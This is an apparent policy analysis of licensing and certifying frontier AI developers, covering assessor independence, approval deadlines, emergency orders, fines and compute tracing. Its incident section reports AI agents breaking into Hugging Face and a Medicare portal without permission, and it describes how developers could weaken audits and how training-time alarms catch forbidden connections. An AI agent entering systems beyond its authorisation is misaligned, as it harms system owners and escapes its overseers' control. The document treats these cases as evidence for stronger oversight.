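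Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make developers pay into a compulsory fund. An oversight body would decide which firms qualify as IVOs, and a separately governed administrator would select one for each assessment, comparing expertise and security before price. A developer could object to an IVO with a documented conflict or without the right qualifications, but could not choose a friendlier one. The administrator would pay the IVO from the fund for completing stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The IVO could not sell the developer advice on fixing the problems it found.

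The IVO would also decide what access it needs. Before testing starts, it would write a plan listing the system version, the methods and the evidence required. The oversight body would check that the requests were proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. If the developer still withheld something important, the IVO could report insufficient evidence, so the developer could not pass by withholding it.

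The American precedents support only part of this plan. Companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises financial auditors, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. Drug companies' fees help fund reviews by the government's own staff. British financial regulation is a closer model, because the regulator can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay.

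The plan also needs several institutions that do not exist yet, which seems excessive for the five to ten American companies at the frontier. A simpler version would have the regulator collect a fee, assign an IVO from the licensed list and publish the reasons for its choice. This would put more power in one agency, but Congress could set it up much sooner.

### Certifying a company or only its systems

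Kalkar and colleagues also argue that a finding should apply to a defined AI service or decision process, not to a developer, model family or brand, and if they are right, certifying developers is a mistake.

They have good reasons, since the same model can draft emails or screen job applicants, and only the second use may need an outside assessment. New tools, users or instructions can also change the risk, so they would have assessors review a finding whenever the developer updates the system. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) similarly favours certifying deployed systems by their real-world results. That works for a hiring tool, whose results accumulate in ordinary use, but not for catastrophic risks, because the result to be measured would be the catastrophe the certificate is meant to prevent.

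Brundage and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the whole company is the most important thing to audit. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, they warn that a correct finding about one system can miss a riskier internal model or a danger that appears only in combination. They also warn that a company can change a filter after the assessment, and that thieves may reach the model's weights through an internal computer even if the public service is secure. Findings about individual systems also go out of date quickly. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to a figure that Kalkar and colleagues cite, so about three would appear between one IVO report and the next.

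These positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Kalkar and colleagues' valuable point is that every finding needs a precisely defined scope, and a finding about a company can have one.

| Finding | What it applies to | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused requests for help with weapons | One version, with its filters and tools | The developer changes any of them |
| Nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval | The company's named data centres | The company changes the procedure or adds a site |
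| The company reported all its large training runs | The company, for a stated period | The next period begins |
| A hospital's triage tool gives reliable advice | The tool as that hospital uses it | The hospital changes the tool or how staff use it |

A developer's certificate should rest mainly on findings like the second and third, with a current list of findings about the developer's models attached. The certificate would not be evidence that the hospital's tool works, and the law should stop the developer from advertising the certificate as a general mark of safety.

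### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies, with privileges similar to an employee's and access to models before release. Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to provide evaluations.

Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited what outside evaluators could see and given them very little time. Having evaluators work in the developer's building could solve this problem. They can also learn of late changes as they happen, whereas the FAA's certification engineers did not hear that MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, had become more powerful.

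But Anthropic and OpenAI made these commitments voluntarily and still largely control the terms. In October, Anthropic promised evaluators "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which leaves open who decides how much is enough. Evaluators who spend every day with a developer's staff may also become reluctant to embarrass them.

Disputes over publishing findings have already begun, and Kalkar and colleagues consider them a threat to evaluators' independence. Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, because a report explaining how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. But they can also use this reason as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. A fair contract would let the developer delay publication of a security flaw for a fixed time, such as 90 days. The evaluators could immediately publish their overall conclusion and a list of what they couldn't examine,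 and send the full report to the government.

California may give embedded evaluators a more official role. An executive order of 18 September required a state agency to recommend by 16 November whether IVOs should work on site at frontier developers. If the state chose the evaluators and defined their right to publish, they would depend much less on the company.

### One assessment from engagement to report

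Suppose Developer C, in the FRONTIER Act's very large tier, needs its first IVO report by the end of June. Even if the IVO is competent and nobody offers a bribe, C could influence the result at every stage.

1. In January, C asks two IVOs for proposals. One wants four months and plans to try removing C's safeguards. The other offers to finish sooner for half the price, and C chooses it. A regulator that assigned the work would compare the plans first.
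2. In February, C suggests concentrating on its public chatbot because it has the most users. C's engineers use a more capable unreleased model every day. The bill covers internal use, but an IVO with little time has to leave something out. The regulator should approve the list of systems before work starts.
3. In March, C lets the IVO query its models only with the filters switched on, citing security. The IVO must report serious limits on its access, so C offers just enough to make the limits look minor. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.
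4. In April, the IVO wants to make 3,000 attempts to get help with a weapon. C says its computers are busy and allows 500, all of which fail. The IVO can now be 95 percent confident only that the success rate is below about 6 in 1,000, instead of 1 in 1,000. "No attempt succeeded" would be true in both cases, so the report should also give the number of attempts and the rate they can rule out.
5. In May, the IVO shows C a draft so that it can correct factual errors, which is fair. C corrects two and asks the IVO to change "serious weakness" to "area for improvement". The government will receive the final report but would have to ask for the draft. The IVO should send it both the draft and C's comments.
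6. In July, C publishes a redacted copy of the report with a summary that C has written itself. The summary opens with the 500 failed attempts. If an official thinks the redactions go too far, the Under Secretary can review them, but the IVO should write the summary.
7. In August, C decides whether to keep the same IVO for the December report. The IVO's staff already knew in May, when they were discussing the wording, that this decision was coming. A fixed three-year contract followed by a compulsory change of IVO would reduce the pressure, and having the regulator assign the next IVO would remove most of it.

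## Granting, refusing, suspending and withdrawing a certificate

An assessor can report that a developer's safeguards are weak, but someone with legal authority has to decide whether the developer may go on building frontier models. The FRONTIER Act does not provide for that decision, because it gives officials no grounds to refuse a registration, though it does let the Secretary of Commerce stop a dangerous model in an emergency. Anyone designing a certification scheme has to build the rest of the procedure from ordinary administrative law.

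### From application to renewal

Suppose Congress gives the job to an office in the Commerce Department. Smith also considers the Department of Energy, which has national laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets, and a new agency. He thinks speed may be the most important quality in whichever body Congress chooses.

C applies on 1 March with its safety framework, its latest assessment and evidence that it can protect its weights. The office should have two weeks to list anything missing, and the time limit for a decision should start only once the application is complete. Otherwise C could file half an application and demand a decision on it, or officials could delay the decision by repeatedly asking for more documents. A limit of 90 days seems reasonable for a company certificate, because C does not need a new one for every model. Reviews of individual models need a shorter limit,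 perhaps 30 days.

If the office refuses to certify C, it should name the condition C failed, describe the evidence and explain what C would have to change. Federal law requires agencies to give at least brief grounds when they deny an application. The office should also publish its reasons for approvals, with security details removed. If it certifies C but refuses a rival with similar safeguards, the rival would have to compare the two decisions to show favouritism.

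Many applicants will deserve a certificate with conditions. Suppose a developer guards its model weights well at its main data centre, but testers manage to copy a file from a second site. The office could certify the developer on condition that it trains no frontier model at the second site until the site passes a repeat test. The law should limit conditions to the risks the scheme covers, so that officials can't demand unrelated favours, such as changes to how a chatbot discusses politics.

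C's first appeal should go to people who took no part in the decision. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary set up expert panels to advise on assessors' licences, and similar panels could hear developers' appeals before they reach a court. During the appeal, a first-time applicant would stay uncertified, but a company that already had a certificate would normally keep it, because a mistaken withdrawal could ruin the company before a court reversed it.

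Jayapal's charters would last ten years, while the FRONTIER Act's registrations last one. A certificate might last two or three years, with an earlier review if the company changes owners. When a licence holder applies for renewal on time, American law generally keeps the old licence in force until the agency decides. This protects C if the office is slow, but a certificate could remain in force many months after the evidence behind it is out of date. The office therefore needs a separate power to suspend a certificate, temporarily stopping some or all of the work.

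Withdrawal ends the certificate. A federal agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before withdrawing the licence. It can skip both if the violation was wilful or if public health or safety requires faster action.

### If the regulator misses its deadline

American drug regulation allows some activities by default and forbids others until the regulator approves them. A company that wants to test a new drug on people may generally start 30 days after it applies unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. But the company may not sell the finished drug until the agency approves it, even if the agency's decision is late.

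Approval by default gives officials a strong reason to decide on time. But a developer could flood the office with documents and wait for the deadline to pass, and a government that disliked the scheme could make it a formality by cutting the office's staff. OpenAI's proposal has this weakness, since a developer could release its model if the government's testers ran out of time. Refusal by default keeps unreviewed models off the market, but it lets officials block a company by doing nothing, without giving reasons a court could examine.

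The better default depends on how much damage a bad decision could do. Suppose a month's delay would cost C and its customers $500 million. If the worst plausible failure would cause $1 billion in damage, waiting is worthwhile only if the review has more than a 50 percent chance of preventing that failure. If the worst failure would cost $1 trillion, as in the earlier example of a disaster that kills 100,000 people, a chance above 0.05 percent is enough.

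The law could therefore make refusal the default when a company applies for its first certificate, or when tests have found a dangerous ability in a model. Approval could be the default for renewals and minor updates. A missed deadline should also count as a refusal that the company can appeal at once, so that a court can order the office to decide within, say, two weeks.

### Approval without published criteria

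In 2026 the United States government began to influence when companies could release their most capable models, using criteria it did not publish. This followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its third section, as described in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026), directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework around it. A developer could ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to be covered. It could then give the government up to 30 days of access before release and help choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The order states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

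Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Reddy writes that the department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not do this reliably, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Mythos later became available again to a small group of approved cyber defenders.

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 26 June. That day it instead released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

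In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted that it was still unclear how reviews would work, which models counted as frontier models and whether the framework was truly voluntary. The White House met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

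The administration holds that companies take part by choice. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) describes the order as asking companies to share previews of powerful models before release. Officials have since put most of the responsibility on developers. In October Scott Kupor, vice chair of a new White House task force on AI, said companies must vet their products before releasing them, but the government would not "just sit around and wait" for their assurances. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he suggested outside audits, with officials able to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He opposed slowing development broadly because other countries would continue.

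Critics see a licensing system that Congress never approved. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to a president deciding in secret who gets a model and when. For example, the White House could give one party's national committee early access before an election and deny it to the other, or approve a model from a company in which the president's family had invested while holding back a rival's. The think tank also distrusts the administration's motives towards Anthropic, because the Defense Department had been fighting in court since earlier in the year to label the company a supply chain risk.

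Reddy thinks the framework's incentives would have made it close to compulsory anyway. A developer can find out whether a classified test covers its model only by approaching the government, and early access for trusted partners gives companies that take part a commercial advantage. He thinks developers would be unlikely to ignore the framework after what happened to Anthropic.

The order forbade nothing, so the framework was not legally a licence. But a company that had just watched a competitor withdraw its two best models had good reason to treat a government request as an instruction. OpenAI's statement shows that the request changed its launch. Fear of export controls is a plausible reason, but that is an inference.

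Some of the secrecy is justified. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. But it could publish the deadline, the name of the official who decides and how to appeal without revealing the tests. Secrecy can also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview of the framework, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish it.

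The White House then took a lighter approach. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists commitments to internal controls, a team to check them and an independent external auditor. Trump called it "self-policing". The accord is voluntary and gives officials no power to approve or refuse a model.

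The government has since added dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

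Stronger rules may follow. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, told an interviewer that the public wants to know "the government is the cop on the beat". According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force is considering compulsory incident reports. Its recommendations are due about 1 February. Trahan criticized the task force for lacking a lasting strategy backed by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena the August framework. Passing a law will be harder because the majorities Lau and colleagues report (at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats) are too small to override a veto.

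### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would set out a public procedure for stopping a model. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule that official.

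The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of a disaster. Read literally, this definition covers any such risk that exists now, even if the disaster might be years away. A Secretary could therefore use the emergency power against almost any model with a dangerous ability. Congress could prevent this by requiring evidence that serious harm is likely to occur before the ordinary procedure could deal with it.

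An order would begin as a *provisional order*, which needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger left no time. A *final order* would require a written finding with the facts and main reasons. If C contested an order, the longest timetable would be:

| Day | Event |
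|---|---|
| 0 | C receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for the Secretary to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for C to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if C waited until day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order expires unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 expires unless the Secretary renews it |

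The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. C could ask the Secretary to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days. C could not avoid the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it, because orders normally cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's outputs.

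At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means information that supports a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer. A finding would have to include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for making one, so the Secretary could avoid the requirement by not publishing any.

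C could not go to court, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary issued a final order, which might be 45 days after the model stopped. C would then have to sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it, and the judge could overturn it only on grounds such as its being arbitrary or unlawful. The public might also learn of the order late, because the Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

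These protections for C are weak in the first six weeks, but much stronger than those in June. The main export control statute exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules on agency procedure and court review. The Office of Rep. Trahan presents the emergency section as the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would make other restrictions on those grounds unenforceable, including the president's. Yet an official could avoid the section by giving a different reason. If Commerce said it wanted to keep a model away from foreign rivals, the June restrictions might still be lawful. The bill should also cover export orders that in practice take a model away from American users.

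The exclusivity rule could also interfere with certification. If the authority suspended C's certificate because of an imminent catastrophic risk, C could argue that only an emergency order can do that. To avoid this, a certification law would need to refer expressly to the emergency section. The AI Kill Switch Act would need to do the same, since it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials.

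### Asking a judge first

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed a near-term risk before it could block the model. The developer would not lose any business until then, and a president who wanted to punish a company by blocking its model would also need a judge's agreement.

American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once. Expertise is a harder problem than speed. A judge with a few hours to read classified test results may defer to the government, which defeats the purpose of involving a judge, or may demand more certainty than anyone can offer about a new kind of danger.

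Combining the two bills' approaches would work better than either alone. The Secretary could stop a model immediately, but the order would expire after seven days unless a judge confirmed it. C would then lose at most a week, instead of up to 45 days, to an unjustified order, and the government would not have to wait for a judge while a model was attacking hospitals.

### Which penalties would deter a developer

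The FRONTIER Act would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for most violations, or $10 million for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast puts the AI Kill Switch Act's fines at $2 million a day, and $20 million for defying an emergency order. The EU AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

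Suppose Developer C earned $6 billion last year, Developer D earned $65 billion, and each commits a single violation that lasts 90 days.

| Maximum penalty | Developer C | Share of C's revenue | Developer D | Share of D's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, $1 million a day | $90 million | 1.5% | $90 million | 0.14% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, $2 million a day | $180 million | 3% | $180 million | 0.28% |
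| FRONTIER Act emergency order, $10 million a day | $900 million | 15% | $900 million | 1.4% |
| AI Kill Switch Act emergency order, $20 million a day | $1.8 billion | 30% | $1.8 billion | 2.8% |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $180 million | 3% | $1.95 billion | 3% |

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose releasing a model 90 days early, without a required safeguard, adds profit equal to 2 percent of yearly revenue. That is $120 million for C and $1.3 billion for D.

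At $1 million a day, both companies would profit from the violation even if they were certain to pay. The EU's fine would deter either company only if the company's chance of paying were above 67 percent. At $10 million a day, a 13 percent chance of paying would be enough to deter C, but D would still gain $400 million after paying in full. At $20 million a day, D's chance of paying would have to exceed 72 percent to deter it.

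Fixed daily fines are also harshest on small companies. The same $90 million fine would be three times the $30 million that Developer A has earned since it started. A better rule would set the maximum fine as a percentage of worldwide revenue and add any profit from the violation. If officials detected half of all violations, the fine in this example would have to be at least 4 percent of revenue to remove the incentive to break the rules. Since the gain from a violation could easily be larger, a maximum of 10 percent seems more sensible.

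The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which would cut the 90 days short. Anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. Losing $90 million in fines may not matter to D's executives, but they have as much reason to fear prison as C's do. Congress could extend the criminal penalty to people who knowingly build a frontier model without a certificate.

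The bill's current fine for operating without registration, $10,000 a day, is far too low for that purpose. It comes to $3.65 million a year, less than the $10 million C might pay to insure itself against $1 billion of damage. If Congress turned registration into certification and kept this fine, a developer could save money by ignoring the scheme.

### Why withdrawal is hard, and what can replace it

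Suppose C has repeatedly lied to its assessor and the authority wants to withdraw its certificate. By then, hospitals may use C's models to summarise patient records, and government agencies may use them to find flaws in their own networks. Stopping everything overnight could cause more harm in the first week than the dangerous ability was likely to cause. C's managers would know this, so they might not take the threat of withdrawal seriously.

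An authority that can choose only between a fine and closure will usually choose the fine, a problem banking regulators have also faced. In 2012 HSBC admitted to serious failures in its controls on money laundering. The bank could have lost its US charter if it had been convicted of a crime, and prosecutors settled for $1.9 billion instead.

A regulator needs options between taking no action and withdrawing a certificate. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could apply only to particular users, purposes or ways of accessing a model, or only while certain safeguards were missing. A certification law could allow the same kinds of limited orders for ordinary violations.

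| Measure | Stops | Allows to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training runs | C's next model | Existing services |
| Ban on new customers | C's growth | Service for hospitals and others that depend on it |
| Loss of one function, such as access to outside networks | The most dangerous uses | Writing, translation and analysis |
| Return to an earlier model | Use of the dangerous model | The same services at lower quality |
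| Access for vetted users only | Public access | Work such as defending networks |
| Outside monitor with a veto | Risky decisions by C's managers | Everything the monitor allows |

These measures work only if C can carry them out. In June, a restriction on some users became a shutdown for all of them because Anthropic could not reliably identify foreign nationals. A certificate should therefore require a developer to show every year that it can switch off a single function, block a group of users and return to an earlier model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to remain able to stop or shut down their systems. This is a start, but a less drastic control would be useful more often.

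If the authority withdraws the certificate, customers need time to move, perhaps 90 days in which they can keep using an earlier model. C would still have its model weights after that, so its duty to guard them must outlast the certificate. Otherwise, withdrawal would leave the most dangerous files with a company that no longer had to protect them.

Withdrawing C's certificate cannot bring back weights that C has already published. An emergency order would bind C, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps them to evade it, but not an unconnected person who had already downloaded the model. Officials could ask websites to remove their copies, but people could keep sharing other copies.

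Withdrawing a certificate from a maker of DNA synthesizers could stop new sales immediately. The machines the maker had already sold would still need screening, which its bankruptcy plan could cover. Quantum computers are the easiest to restrict, because an operator can refuse code-breaking jobs and still run chemistry calculations for other customers.

### Limits in American law

Developers will probably challenge a licensing law in court. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, warned in March that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast.

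*Delegation* is the first likely ground for a legal challenge. Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a law for lacking one since 1935, and it kept this lenient test in a 2025 case about telephone subsidies. A statute that listed the risks and conditions would very likely pass.

An agency that claimed licensing powers under an older law would be in a much weaker position. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. Creating a general licensing system for AI would probably count as such a decision, so doing it by executive order would be legally risky.

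The courts also restrict how much of its power the government can hand to private bodies. An independent verification organization can examine C and recommend a result, but a public official should make the decision. This adds a legal reason to ARI's practical ones for keeping the final judgement on safeguards inside the government.

*Due process* means that the government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away something a person has a right to, and courts treat many existing licences as such a right. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer's licence after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court allowed the state to act before a hearing but required a prompt one afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's hearing would finish within 40 days of the order. A court might accept that timing in a real emergency, but C could reasonably object to a hearing officer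 chosen by the Secretary who issued the order.

Free speech is the least settled question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects encryption source code as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument, so they look more like the DVD program. But a model also produces text, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not yet prepared to decide whether a chatbot's output counts as speech.

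The free-speech argument is weak against rules on guarding weights or reporting thefts, stronger against a ban on publishing weights, and strongest against a condition on what opinions a model may express. If a court treated publishing weights as speech, a rule that refused permission whenever officials missed their deadline would almost certainly be unconstitutional under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). In that case, which was about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a licensing board to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove its own case. For open-weight models, Congress could avoid the problem by requiring the authority, if it wants to block publication, to ask a judge before its deadline runs out.

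The ban on state duties in the FRONTIER Act's July text would prevent states from requiring developers to obtain "certification", "registration" or "other approval" connected with catastrophic risk. Under Trahan's November outline, however, California could require a certificate even if Congress did not.

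## Finding breaches and uncertified developers, at home and abroad

An authority has to detect certified developers that break their conditions and companies that build a covered technology without a certificate. A certified developer has given the authority its address, its records and the name of a responsible officer, so inspectors know where to look. To find a company that never applied, the authority has to trace purchases the company cannot avoid, such as chips, electricity or cooling equipment.

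### Incident reports and two breaches in 2026

Two incidents show what a duty to report can achieve. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

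The other breach happened earlier but took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. The portal held aggregated figures, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to review old training incidents.

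| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review |
| OpenAI knew of its agents' part by | 20 July | 12 August |
| End of a 72-hour deadline | 23 July | 15 August |
| OpenAI disclosed its part | Later in July | 10 September |

A 72-hour deadline, like the FRONTIER Act's, would have saved at most about a week in the Hugging Face case. It would have helped more to have an authority that could order every certified developer to search its logs as soon as Hugging Face announced the attack.

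In the Medicare case, the deadline would have moved the report 26 days earlier. But up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and OpenAI's email passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and a deadline that starts on discovery cannot shorten that period.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that the company had waited to tell people because it wanted to understand the facts first. He now thinks it is better to tell them early, even with partial information. A law could therefore require a short first report within 72 hours and a full one later.

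Who receives the report also matters. OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. The FRONTIER Act would not have solved this, because the reports it requires go to an American official. A certificate should require the developer to also tell the owner of the affected system, and each country should name an office that receives such reports day and night.

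The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline. California's law, already in force in June, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. It counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so the Medicare breach probably didn't qualify. According to CSIS, New York allows 72 hours, and the EU's code of practice, like California's law, varies the deadline by severity. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control, but a developer could argue that it never lost control of an agent it could switch off. Trahan's rewrite would reportedly expand incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues. The rewrite should expressly cover any case in which a developer's model enters someone else's system without permission, whether or not the developer has released the model.

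Australia is also considering compulsory reports, which OpenAI says it would welcome. In *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026), the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo says governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers. That may punish a developer after a breach, but it would not help anyone find the breach.

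### Logs, alarms and inspections

Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The useful evidence was in OpenAI's own logs, and its August review would have found nothing if it had deleted them after 30 days. OpenAI's current review goes back to November 2025. A certificate should therefore require developers to keep agents' logs for at least a year.

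Searching that many logs is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 chips. It has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the inquiry that it had found no similar Australian case. How reassuring this is depends on how well Anthropic searched, so an inspector should be able to choose some of the searches and see the results.

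Inspectors cannot find rare breaches by reading logs at random. Suppose a developer records a billion runs, of which 100 contain a breach. An inspector who reads 10,000 runs has about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing a breach.

Checking the developer's alarms is more practical. OpenAI now monitors models during training and gets an alert if one uses the internet in a way it should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported Kwon's statement that this had let the company warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. An inspector could stage a harmless but forbidden connection without warning, then check that the alarm goes off and a report arrives on time.

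### Whistleblowers

If managers leave a training run out of the records, alarms and logs are of little use, and an employee may be the only source of information about it. CSIS found that most of the laws and proposals it compared protect whistleblowers, but New York's does not.

Whistleblower protection can also be too narrow. California's AI law specifically protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who notices an unreported training run would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A certification law should protect everyone who works for the developer, including contractors, and let them report directly to the authority.

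Whistleblower protection should probably come before better tracking of computation, since it needs no new technology and is one of the few ways to learn about secret internal use. *Certified Safe* reverses that order, treating tracking as urgent and protection as needed by the time approvals begin. Congress could also offer rewards large enough to make up for a lost career. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. If it collected a $90 million fine, the reward would be $9 million to $27 million.

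### Tracing chips and rented computing

A company that trains a frontier model without a certificate needs thousands of advanced chips. The chip maker sees the first sale, but many chips pass through server makers and distributors before they reach a data centre. Inside the United States, no general federal rule requires a buyer of 20,000 chips to tell the government. The 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report large computing clusters, but President Trump rescinded it.

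American exporters have to find out much more about their customers. The November 2026 licensing rule for data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries applies above the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, 750 chips would need about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26.

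Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). American companies that receive chips in five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, do not need a licence but must report monthly. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them for restricted customers, according to National Law Review.

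A certification scheme could use the same method at home. Cloud companies would check who is behind each large customer, ask for its certificate and report any training run above a set size. They can recognise such a run without reading the customer's data, because it keeps thousands of chips working at nearly full capacity for weeks and constantly exchanging information.

Congress should write this power into law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had previously advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its export rules. The department had also backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, which may make it harder to persuade a court that it already had that authority.

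If a developer owns its data centre, no cloud company can report it, but the electricity supplier would still notice. A site with 20,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, needs 28 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Electricity use shows how large a site is, but an inspector would have to visit to learn what the chips are being used for.

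Investigating a suspected breach can also take a long time. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, is accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated the company for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. The department says it followed proper procedure.

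Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud providers to verify where its chips are, and the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make location checks compulsory for exported chips. These checks could expose smuggling but would not reveal who is renting a chip that is where it should be.

### Training across many sites and copied weights

A developer can hide a training run by splitting it across data centres. If it rented 740 chips at each of 27 data centres, it would have almost 20,000 chips without exceeding the 750-chip limit anywhere. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) warned about this in *International Governance of Civilian AI* and suggested that reports from data centres would help regulators spot it. The November rule counts linked sites together if they work as a single pool, as Holland & Knight explain. But if the developer connects the sites itself, each operator may see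 only an ordinary customer.

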